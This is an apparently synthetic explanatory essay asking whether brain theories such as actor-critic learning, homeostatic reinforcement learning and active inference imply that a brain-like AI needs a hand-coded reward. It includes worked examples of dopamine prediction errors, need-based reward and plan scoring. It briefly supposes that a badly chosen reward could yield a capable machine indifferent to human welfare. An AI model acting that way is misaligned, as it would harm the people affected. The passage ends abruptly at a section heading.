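# Whether rival theories of the brain imply that a brain-like AI needs a hand-coded reward

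## The claim that a brain-like AI would need a hand-coded reward

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the full range of things that people, and groups of people, do with their intelligence because it runs learning and reasoning algorithms similar in principle to the brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has argued since 2022 that such a machine would contain a reward function written by its engineers. This function would do for the machine what innate drives such as hunger and pain do for an animal, and a badly chosen one would produce a capable machine with no regard for human welfare. But neuroscientists disagree about how the brain works, and some of their theories don't use reward at all. If one of those theories is right, a machine built on the brain's principles might have no reward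 function for engineers to write, or it might have an equivalent component under a different name.

Byrnes and the rival theorists share a few terms. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards in future. The reward function is the rule that produces the reward. For a chess program, that rule can be as simple as giving +1 to the player who delivers checkmate and −1 to the loser. A policy is what the program has learned about which action to take in each situation. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the program will observe and what its actions will lead to. Reinforcement learning is "model-based" when the program uses such a model to plan. A probabilistic prior is a set of expectations held before any evidence arrives. Someone who packs an umbrella for Glasgow without checking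 the forecast is acting on a prior about rain. Expecting rain doesn't mean wanting it, but active inference, one of the rival theories, uses priors to express goals.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, uses "learning from scratch" to describe any system whose first outputs help the organism no more often than chance, and which becomes useful only by learning within the organism's lifetime. A neural network that starts with random weights fits the definition, as does a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone writes to it. Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This portion, which he calls the learning subsystem, consists of the cortex and striatum (together about 80% of the brain, including the hippocampus and amygdala) and the cerebellum (about 10%).

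The genome still gives a learning system that is useless at birth the rules by which its connections change, the rules for turning what it has learned so far into an output, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. The hypothesis also doesn't put nurture above nature. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge a good song but has no recipe for singing one. The learning parts of its brain work out how to sing it by trial and error, and the resulting song is innate in the ordinary sense of the word. A circuit needs more than lasting change to count as such a system. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, but Byrnes regards it as something like a counter variable in a computer program.

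The evidence is uneven. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that a newborn's cortex does not yet direct the movements of the body or face and takes over only gradually, during the first year and later. If so, the brainstem would run most of what newborns can do. The cortex also looks much the same from region to region although it handles vision, language and planning, which could be explained by a general learner that receives different inputs in different places. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If the wiring at that scale is random, the cells downstream can do nothing useful with it until they learn. The biggest source of Byrnes's own confidence is that he has assumed the hypothesis for years and kept finding satisfying explanations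 under it, which is hard for a sceptic to weigh.

Some researchers doubt that the learner starts blank. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the brain comes with innate modules for particular subjects, and other researchers think of the cortex as a network that evolution has already trained. On either view, the genome would still be the source of any innate preferences, but those preferences might be mixed in with knowledge inside the cortex rather than stored separately.

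### The steering subsystem

The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem. It keeps the animal breathing, runs reflexes, and sends the learning subsystem its training signals, including reward.

Squirrels and humans have broadly the same kind of cortex, yet squirrels grow up to bury nuts and humans grow up to deceive one another. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of the theory, the researcher Adam Marblestone attributes this difference to innate circuits that guide what each animal learns. A child's circuits direct attention to faces, voices and other people's behaviour, while a young squirrel's may direct it to acorns. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on the game and reward programmers give it.

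Steering circuits need their own sensory processing. The genome cannot attach a reward to the neurons in the visual cortex that recognise faces, because learning determines which neurons those will be. The brainstem has a separate and mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, with crude detectors for faces, motion and threats. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Circuits like these cannot detect concepts such as debt or a colleague's respect. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, tie such concepts to innate reactions.

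Cell biology offers some support for the division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons by their active genes. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat a fairly small set of types in enormous numbers. They take this as a sign that the two groups do different jobs, because a learning system improves with more copies of the same parts, while each drive or reflex needs its own specialized parts. They describe the steering subsystem as the organism's reward function.

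Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help with the writing, so their paper is not an independent discovery of the model. The cell counts are also evidence of innate complexity in general, not of reward in particular. One of the paper's examples is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit fires dozens of head muscles in sequence while tracking the breath, none of which requires a reward signal. A neuroscientist could therefore accept the atlases and still reject reward altogether.

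### The inference from brains to machines

Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the January 2026 revision of the series, states the view as it now stands. On this view, the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that researchers have not yet invented. Its reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from it. Programmers who build brain-like AGI will likewise have a "reward function slot in their source code", and can put whatever they want in it.

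The step from animals to machines can be called the hand-coded reward inference. With friends and lions as an illustration, it goes as follows.

1. The part of the brain that builds up knowledge of the world learns from scratch.
2. A learner that starts blank has nothing in it that makes friends good and lions bad. It can come to predict that friends share food and that lions bite, but a prediction does not rank one outcome above another.
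3. Something outside the learner must therefore supply the evaluation.
4. In animals the genome does so, by building a hypothalamus and brainstem that reward some outcomes and penalise others.
5. A brain-like AGI would have the same kind of learner and no genome. Its engineers would stand in the genome's place.
6. So the engineers would have to write a reward function, and everything the machine came to want would depend on it, directly or indirectly.

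Some of Byrnes's arguments for the second and third steps apply more broadly than others. One of the narrower arguments concerns MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns its own model of each game. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. This is surely true of MuZero, but its designers gave it no other source of preference, so the example cannot show what would happen in a system whose goals come from something other than a reward function.

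A broader argument rests on Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. Byrnes argues that without the steering subsystem, the cortex can only build a predictive model of its sensory input, and such a model describes only what is. If one accepts Hume's law, the argument applies to any purely predictive learner, whatever its design. Byrnes grants that some people don't accept it.

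Byrnes also cites evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as well as others that control aggression. He expects the same of humans, so friendship would originate in the same region as hunger. This is good evidence that evolution built kind behaviour into the hypothalamus, but weaker evidence about reward, because a cell group might produce a behaviour without rewarding anything.

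Large language models are an apparent counterexample to the inference. A model trained only to continue human text will write warmly about friends and warily about lions, though no engineer wrote a reward for either. Byrnes attributes these models' abilities overwhelmingly to imitation, which turns observations of human behaviour directly into behaviour. He replies that nothing in biology learns this way, not even a child copying a parent, so this kind of imitation won't help with brain-like AGI. His reply preserves the inference by restricting it to systems that don't learn this way. It also leaves open the possibility, which matters for the rival theories, that evaluation can come from training data, which lies outside the learner and which engineers collect but do not write.

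### A weak reading and a strong one

The six steps can lead to a weak conclusion or a much stronger one. The weak conclusion is that some content about what to pursue must come from outside the learner. The stronger one adds that this content takes the form of a separate reward function, which engineers write and could replace without changing the rest of the design.

If the learner starts blank, the weak reading follows almost from logic alone. The strong reading needs support from anatomy or engineering, and Byrnes (2025) offers some in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He locates the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the machinery that learns from reward in the cortex, basal ganglia and other areas. If the brain does separate the two, a machine built on the same plan presumably would too. Byrnes also complains that hardly anyone working between neuroscience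 and AI studies the reward function itself.

Even people who think in terms of reward do not always assume the strong reading. A commenter on *Reward function design: a starter pack*, a companion to that post, asks why anyone who could express the desired motivation perfectly in code would keep a reward function at all. That programmer could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation directly into the planner. Engineers would then have written the machine's goals, as the weak reading allows, but there would be no reward function to swap.

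In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, Byrnes sorted what engineers could put in a hand-coded reward by how badly they would need it. Some curiosity drive is probably essential, since an agent that rarely receives a reward may otherwise learn nothing. Social instincts are not needed for intelligence, because high-functioning sociopaths are intelligent despite having very different ones. Byrnes therefore does not expect an AGI to have them unless someone works out how they operate and persuades the developers to include them. The last category is anything else a programmer can code, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell or to make stock prices rise. Marblestone likewise concludes that any brain-like AGI would need "at least a simple steering subsystem".

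So a brain-like AI would need some hand-coded reward, but the part that intelligence requires may be small and may have nothing to do with human welfare. Curiosity also complicates the strong reading, because a curiosity drive rewards novelty or surprise, and what counts as surprising depends on what the learner already predicts. Engineers would write the rule, but calculating each reward would require the learner's world model.

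### The condition on the argument

In the EleutherAI talk, Byrnes said his work will probably be at least somewhat useful if AGI ends up in the general category of model-based reinforcement learning. If it does not, he said, "maybe what I'm talking about won't be so useful". When a listener asked what "brain-like" meant, Byrnes answered that the most important thing was whether the system is model-based reinforcement learning. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* had been more specific in 2022. It likened the safety-relevant aspects of brain-like AGI to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component learns how good situations are and another learns what to do in them.

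The condition can fail in two ways. First, AGI might arrive by a route that owes little to the brain. Marblestone accepts that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model is of little use to AI safety. Whether they will be is a forecast about technology that can't be settled by neuroscience. Second, engineers might copy the brain, but the brain might not be a reinforcement learner. Byrnes thinks it should be uncontroversial that it is one, and his use of "brain-like" assumes this. Someone with a different theory of the brain could build a machine based on that theory and call it brain-like with as much justification, without accepting that the brain has a reward function to copy.

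Three questions about each theory help decide whether a brain-like AI would still need a hand-coded reward. First, does the content of preference come from a genome or designer, from data, or from the system's own experience? Second, is that content separable, meaning that somebody could change or replace it without changing the world model? Third, is it engineer-specified, meaning that the designers fix it and the system does not acquire it?

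Whether a system's goals are separable from its knowledge doesn't settle whether engineers specified them. A chess program's reward is both separable and engineer-specified. The tastes that a language model picks up by imitation come from data and are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography. A system might also keep its goals in one clearly marked place but learn them from its own experience, which would make them separable but not engineer-specified. Even in Byrnes's model, some desires are separable and others are not. The innate drives are separable, which is why squirrels and humans can have similar learning systems but pursue such different goals. An adult's wish to get out of debt develops from those drives and decades of learned knowledge, so nobody could replace it just by rewriting the drives.

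## Actor-critic theories and the fixed reward signal

The case for a hand-coded reward is strongest if the brain is an actor-critic learner. In this design, a critic learns to estimate how much reward each situation will lead to, and an actor uses those estimates to learn what to do. Both learn from scratch and depend on a reward that neither of them produces. Neuroscientists found evidence for this theory in the 1990s, when they discovered brain cells whose firing closely follows the error signal that trains actor-critic programs.

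### How the critic and the actor learn

For each situation s, the critic estimates a value, V(s), which is the total reward still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, by an amount set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

A critic could learn by waiting until everything has happened, adding up the rewards and then correcting its estimates, but it would have to remember all that time which estimates needed correcting. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, makes a correction at every step. It relies on the fact that accurate values agree with one another. On average, V(s) should equal the reward r that comes next plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′. The temporal-difference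 error measures any disagreement:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

δ is positive when things go better than the critic predicted and negative when they go worse. The critic then shifts V(s) by a fixed fraction of δ, the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light (the cue) and then gets a drop of juice. The juice gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the learning rate is 0.5. The trial ends with the juice, so V(s′) is 0. The last two rows of the table show two possible versions of the third trial.

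| Trial | V(cue) before | r | δ | V(cue) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: juice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2: juice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3: no juice | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3: juice, but the reward rule now gives −1 | 0.75 | −1 | −1.75 | −0.125 |

If the juice keeps coming, learning moves the error from the juice to the light. V(cue) approaches 1, so the error at the juice shrinks towards 0. The light comes on without warning, taking the monkey from a situation worth roughly 0 to one worth nearly 1, so the error δ at the light grows to nearly 1.

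The formula also explains a result called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food. When experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. The light already fully predicts the food, so δ is 0 and the rat's predictions don't change.

The actor learns from the same error, δ. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A wrong turn may do no harm until the rat reaches a dead end many steps later, and by then it is hard to tell which turn was to blame. If the critic has learned a value for each position, the value drops at the wrong turn itself, so the actor can make that turn less likely straight away. Even a very crude actor, which repeats its last action while δ is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random,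 reproduces the way bees forage among flowers that vary in how much they yield.

### What happens when the reward changes

The formula takes r as an input. If every value starts at 0 and r is always 0, then δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step, and neither the critic nor the actor ever changes. Random starting values would make no lasting difference in trials that end, like these, because without reward the errors gradually shrink them to 0. A learned value can stand in for reward for a while. Once the light has a high value, a sound that regularly comes before it will gain value too, but only because juice gave the light its value. Byrnes's example of MuZero with its reward fixed at zero is one case of this dependence on reward. In any learner of this kind, preferences ultimately come from a reward rule that the learner did not make.

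The rule is also easy to replace. In the last row of the table, someone has changed the reward for juice from 1 to −1 between trials. The new rule applies immediately and produces an error of −1.75, but V(cue) falls only to −0.125 and takes four more trials to come within 0.06 of −1. The monkey's knowledge of the world doesn't change, since it still expects juice after the light.

The length of the lag depends on what the learner stores. A critic that stores only a single number for the light has to relearn that number. A learner that also remembers that juice follows the light can apply the new rule to the expected juice and get −1 immediately. A brain-like AGI would presumably have a world model and so could do the same. Its engineers could then expect some of its preferences to adjust quickly to a new reward function and others, such as habits, to adjust more slowly.

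### Dopamine as the error signal

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to regions including the striatum and the frontal cortex. Researchers had linked these neurons to reward well before anyone connected them with temporal-difference learning. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food.

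Schultz and colleagues describe more exact evidence from recordings of single neurons. A monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. In the juice example, the positive error likewise moves to the cue, and the error is negative when the juice is missing.

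The timing is hard to explain if the neurons simply respond to juice or to any pleasant surprise. When experimenters delivered expected juice half a second early or late, the bursts came back. Firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early.

Researchers were slow to accept the match. Read Montague, a co-author of the paper, recalls in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society article that an initial primate study was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996. The match has since become the main evidence that brains use something like actor-critic learning, although neuroscientists still dispute how much of dopamine's activity the formula covers.

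The recordings are better evidence for the prediction error than for the rule that determines reward. To calculate the error, δ, the brain must add r to a signal for the change in predicted value. Schultz and colleagues propose that this happens at the dopamine neurons, but their model takes r as given. They also note that a food's value to an animal can vary with the animal's internal state and past experience, so a monkey's r for juice is unlikely to be a fixed number. They treat the matter as simple for engineered systems, where the design goals determine what counts as reward or punishment.

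The paper also describes a limit to learning from a single number. The neurons fire in much the same way for a piece of apple as for a drop of juice, and few of them respond to unpleasant things such as a puff of air on the hand. An animal that learned only from this signal might seek food when it was thirsty, so some other part of the brain must keep track of the animal's different needs.

### Byrnes's version

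Artificial agents such as Dreamer combine an actor and a critic with a learned world model. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar, with many more signals passing between the learning and steering subsystems. One of his examples is a person who is downstairs, feels cold and goes up to fetch a sweater.

1. The cortex produces a thought: "I'll go and put on my sweater." Its world model and the senses limit what it can produce. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot sincerely think that they are doing it.
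2. The Thought Assessors score the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mainly in and around the striatum. Each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps, crying or the release of a stress hormone. One of them predicts how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. This predictor is the critic.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive the scores, together with direct information about temperature, pain and hunger. Innate circuits there combine all this into the actual valence.
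4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can move the muscles. If it is negative, the thought gives way to another one.
5. The actual signals train the learning subsystem. Each assessor adjusts towards the signal it was trying to predict, and the cortex comes to produce more thoughts with positive valence.

The person needs a reason to keep climbing the stairs for the half-minute before the sweater makes them any warmer. During that time the innate circuits receive no evidence about whether the plan is working, so they mostly send the critic's prediction back unchanged as the actual valence. Once the sweater is on, the circuits use signals from the skin to set the valence themselves, which overrides the prediction and corrects it for next time.

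Byrnes's critic predicts the next override, while a textbook critic predicts the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes prefers his version partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. In a game such as Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two kinds of critic would make the same predictions.

The assessors could also explain how an innate drive responds to something that played no part in its evolution. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His shame would come largely from a negative signal in the steering subsystem, which contains no concept of a scientist or admiration. As with faces in the visual cortex, the genome could not have wired the signal to the right neurons in advance.

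On Byrnes's account, the connection forms by prediction. An assessor for that signal starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Inputs that help to predict the signal grow stronger, and the rest fade. Suppose an innate circuit makes a small child feel bad at the sight of a scornful face. The child's assessor might first respond to raised voices and later to the thought that a teacher is disappointed. By adulthood, realising that an admired colleague has noticed the mistake could set off the reaction, even without a scornful face. The genome would have supplied the reaction and the predictor, but the person would have learned from experience to react to the colleague noticing.

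Direct evidence for this arrangement is thin. Marblestone points to the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the brain structure where the fly learns associations. A brain can apparently have many teaching signals at once, which would help with the problem of telling food from water. But this finding in flies doesn't establish that a human brain has an assessor for shame. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes says he has no decisive proof of it.

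### Reward as the satisfaction of a need

Neither the dopamine recordings nor the Thought Assessors explain how innate circuits arrive at a number for a drink of water. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula. They treat the body's condition as a list of quantities, such as temperature and glucose, each with a set point, or ideal level. An animal's drive, D, is its distance from those set points. The reward for any event is the amount by which the event reduces the drive:

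r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for water is 10 units and drive is the distance from that point. If an animal is at 4 units, a drink of 3 units reduces its drive from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. At 8 units, the same drink takes the animal to 11 and reduces its drive from 2 to 1, for a reward of 1. At 10 units, the drink increases its drive from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. This would explain how the value of food or water can vary with an animal's state even if the reward function never changes.

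The full formula raises each distance to a power n, adds the results and takes the mth root. With suitable exponents, food becomes more rewarding the hungrier the animal is, and hunger lowers the reward for satisfying other needs. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the exponents and set points to evolution.

They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. A version of the argument with separate time steps is short. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at each step. The discounted sum of the rewards is

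(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can get more reward only by making the later deviations smaller. If γ were 1, the intermediate terms would cancel, and only the first and last states would matter. An animal could then go hungry for a week without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate at the end.

Combining needs with learning explains behaviour that a simple thermostat could not produce. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in their temperature shrank. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, warming up early produces reward by preventing a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

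Bodily needs could also plausibly influence the dopamine signal. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that respond to deprivation excite dopamine neurons, as does the hunger hormone ghrelin. Leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's supplies of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit dopamine neurons. This supports Byrnes's view that the hypothalamus helps determine reward.

The approach may extend beyond food and water. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. If company has something like a set point, the same formula could make it rewarding.

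A machine has no glucose level to maintain, so engineers who borrowed this scheme would have to choose its variables, their set points and the exponents. Any variable they left out would have no effect on reward. If they left out human welfare, the machine might still learn to protect it as a means of keeping some other variable at its set point, but it would have no reason to continue if it found a better means. Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that drive is equivalent to the improbability of a bodily state, which is close to how active inference expresses goals.

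### How separate the reward rule is

In all these models, one could in principle change the reward rule without changing the world model. Keramati and Gutkin did so in a simulation of overeating. They gave simulated animals food with the same nutritional content in two conditions, but added a constant bonus to the reward for eating in one condition. Animals without the bonus settled at the set point, while those with the bonus kept eating and settled above it.

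But the rule often takes learned signals as its inputs. In an experiment on thirsty animals, one group could peck a key to receive water in the mouth, and another could peck to receive the same amount directly in the stomach. Only the first group learned to use the key. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the animal uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate what a drink will do for its body, and that reward depends on this estimate. Such estimates may be innate or learned. If they are learned, the reward depends partly on experience.

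Songbirds are a clearer case. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes out closer to that song or further from it. The instinct to copy may be innate, but the bird has to learn the song, so two birds with identical instincts and different tutors would get different rewards for the same note. Reward also depends on the setting, because the corrective signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate.

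Byrnes accepts that thoughts alone can trigger innate rewards in people. For example, someone lying in bed can remember a joke, laugh and enjoy laughing. He also accepts that whenever the steering subsystem sends a prediction back unchanged, practically all the information in the signal comes from the learning subsystem.

Engineers could change the machine's reward rule without changing its world model, but they could not keep its rewards constant as the world model grew, because new knowledge would change the signals that the rule depends on. Some changes to the rule would also be harder than others. A rule that penalises predicted pain needs an assessor that predicts pain. To penalise predicted dishonesty instead, engineers would first have to train an assessor for dishonesty, which would require some reliable signal of when dishonesty had occurred.

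A rule is still necessary, because remembering the tutor's song doesn't by itself make a young bird copy it. Something has to make resemblance to the song rewarding, and on this theory innate circuitry does. The reward function that engineers would put into the slot described in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* would have to do the same for each learned signal it used.

In an actor-critic brain, therefore, the genome supplies the rule behind preferences, and experience supplies the learned values and some of the standards that the rule applies. In a machine, engineers would take over the genome's part, though they might not write all of it by hand. Byrnes expects humans to write most of the steering code, but he allows for it to include a trained image classifier that does the job of the brainstem's innate detectors. He also thinks that an automated search might set the relative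 strengths of the drives. These parts would still be engineer-specified, because the designers would settle them before the machine began to learn from its own experience. The machine's equivalent of the tutor's song would not be engineer-specified, so even engineers who wrote a flawless rule for copying would need to control what the machine copied.

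## Active inference and goals stated as expectations

Active inference has no reward signal. On this theory, a hungry animal looks for food because its model assigns a high probability to being well fed, and it acts to make its observations match that expectation. The neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London developed the theory with many collaborators, some of whom present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. If they are right about the brain, engineers who copied it would not need to write a reward function, but they would still have to give the machine suitable expectations or arrange for it to acquire them.

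### From predicting to acting

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Byrnes accepts much of this in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He agrees that the cortex predicts sensory input and corrects its model when, for example, a falling ball fails to bounce. But he objects to extending the idea from the cortex to the whole brain, and from perception to motivation.

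The free energy principle is a mathematical principle about anything that keeps itself intact. A fish survives only in a narrow range of conditions, so it must rarely meet observations that are improbable for a fish. Surprise, −ln P(o), measures this improbability, where P(o) is the probability of the observation o under the organism's model. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.693 nats, or one bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

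An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up every possible cause of what it observes. It can calculate free energy, which adds a penalty for inaccurate beliefs:

free energy = −ln P(o) + D

D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes are from the best beliefs it could hold given the observation. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Perception reduces D by improving these beliefs, and action reduces surprise by changing what the organism observes.

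The principle applies to bacteria as well as brains. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, and its defenders partly agree. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) accept that it is not itself a testable hypothesis, but describe it as a framework for generating them. The principle therefore can't settle whether brains have a separate motivational component, since an animal could keep itself intact with or without one.

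Active inference is a more specific proposal, an algorithm for choosing actions, and it could be wrong about the brain. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* explains the two quantities it uses. Free energy measures how well the model fits past observations, and expected free energy scores possible plans against the outcomes the agent prefers.

Roman Leventov, who defends active inference in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), argues that the free energy principle concerns only beliefs about the present, while active inference adds beliefs about the future, which serve as goals. He regards active inference as an algorithm inspired by the principle rather than derived from it, and does not expect the principle to explain where the goals come from.

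### The parts of a discrete model

The simplest versions of active inference divide the world into a finite set of situations and observations. In *Active Inference*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017) simulate a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat starts at the centre. Either the left or the right arm holds food, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm after entering it, so a rat that doesn't know where the food is should visit the cue first.

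The table uses the letters that have become standard for the parts of such a model.

| Part | What it contains | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A: likelihood | The probability of each observation in each situation | The baited arm yields food 98% of the time |
| B: transitions | How each action changes the situation | Choosing an arm takes the rat there, and it can't leave the left or right arm |
| C: prior preferences | A probability for each outcome, high for those the agent seeks | Food is about 20 times as probable as a neutral outcome |
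| D: initial beliefs | The situation in which the agent thinks it starts | At the centre, with the location of the food unknown |
| E: habits | The probability of each plan before the agent scores it | None in this simulation |

A, B and D together make up the world model. Friston and colleagues give rules for learning all three from experience, but no rule for learning C. They chose the preferences in C themselves, assigning a utility of 3 to food, −3 to an empty arm and 0 to anything else, and converted these numbers into probabilities.

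In the simulation, the rat already knew A and B and only had to learn where the food tended to be. After the first couple of trials, the food stayed on the same side. The rat kept visiting the cue first for about 20 trials, then became confident enough to go straight to the food. Its behaviour changed because its beliefs had changed, while its preferences stayed the same.

The model also contains a signal for the rat's confidence in its plans, which Friston and colleagues link to dopamine. With training, this signal came to respond to the cue as well as the food. Schultz and colleagues had seen dopamine neurons in monkeys begin to respond to a cue. Because the model reproduces this change, the change alone does not favour a theory that includes reward.

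### How the agent scores a plan

Expected free energy, G, can be written as

G = −(expected value of ln C(o)) − (expected information gain)

Lower scores are better. The first term is small when a plan will probably lead to preferred outcomes. Information gain is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose an animal has C(food) = 0.881 and C(no food) = 0.119. The negative natural logarithms of the unrounded values are 0.127 and 2.127, so finding no food is 2 nats worse than finding some. The animal can go left, go right or look at a lamp. Dispensers on the left and right release food at random, with odds the animal already knows, so going either way yields no information. The lamp provides no food, but its colour gives the animal one bit of information by showing which of two equally likely places will have food tomorrow.

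| Action | Chance of food | Expected cost of the outcome | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527 | 0 | 0.527 |
| Go right | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.127 + 0.7 × 2.127 = 1.527 | 0 | 1.527 |
| Look at the lamp | 0 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 1.434 |

Going left is best. If something blocked the way left, the animal would do better to look at the lamp than to go right, even though looking would certainly leave it without food that day. With these preferences, one bit of information is worth more than any dispenser that delivers food less than about 35% of the time.

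The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−γG), where G is the plan's score and γ is the agent's confidence in its plans. It is most likely to pick the plan with the lowest score, but it sometimes picks others. With γ = 1, the animal goes left 56% of the time, looks at the lamp 23% and goes right 21%. Raising γ to 4 makes it go left 96% of the time.

The size of C(food) sets how strongly the animal prefers food to no food. A value of 0.881 does not mean that the animal wants to find food on only 88.1% of occasions. A dispenser that always gave food would score 0.127, which is better than 0.527, so the animal would choose guaranteed food if it could.

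### How the mountain car got its goal

An earlier version of active inference had no separate C. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) used a standard reinforcement learning test in which a car must park at the top of a hill. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would receive a reward for reaching the top, or a penalty for every moment elsewhere. Friston and colleagues used neither, and their agent learned no values. They gave it the goal as follows.

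1. They chose the positions and speeds they wanted the car to end up with, clustered around a standstill at the parking place.
2. They built a training world with extra forces that depended on the car's position and speed. They tuned these forces until they carried the car to the parking place by way of the opposite slope.
3. They put the agent in this world for 16 trials with its controls switched off. Random pushes moved the car around, and the agent learned how the forces brought it back.
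4. They removed the extra forces, stopped the agent from learning any more and switched on its controls.

The agent kept predicting the motion it had learned in the training world. Without the forces, the car's motion no longer matched those predictions, so the agent used its controls to remove the mismatch. The car backed up the far slope, climbed the hill and stayed there, even when the researchers added an unexpected wind.

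The agent therefore pursued a goal without any reward signal, but the researchers had chosen that goal in the first step. Friston and colleagues write that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They concede that someone could accuse them of having done all the hard work when they built the training world. They reply that the agent only had to learn a model of the world and never had to work out a policy.

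The experiment is good evidence that a system can do without reward. It does not show that a learner can develop goals with no outside source, because the designers had built the goal into the training data. The goal was also not separable, because the same learned numbers described the forces on the car and determined where it would try to go. The researchers would have had to retune the training world and retrain the agent to make the car park somewhere else. In a later version of the task, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the researchers supplied a cost function instead, and the agent found its goal almost immediately.

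The goal also depended on the agent's confidence in what it had learned. As the researchers lowered that confidence, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then wavered at the bottom of the hill, and finally stopped resisting gravity. They did not test what would happen if the agent kept learning. It might have learned that the forces were gone, stopped expecting to reach the top, and so lost its goal.

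### Innate priors and the dark room

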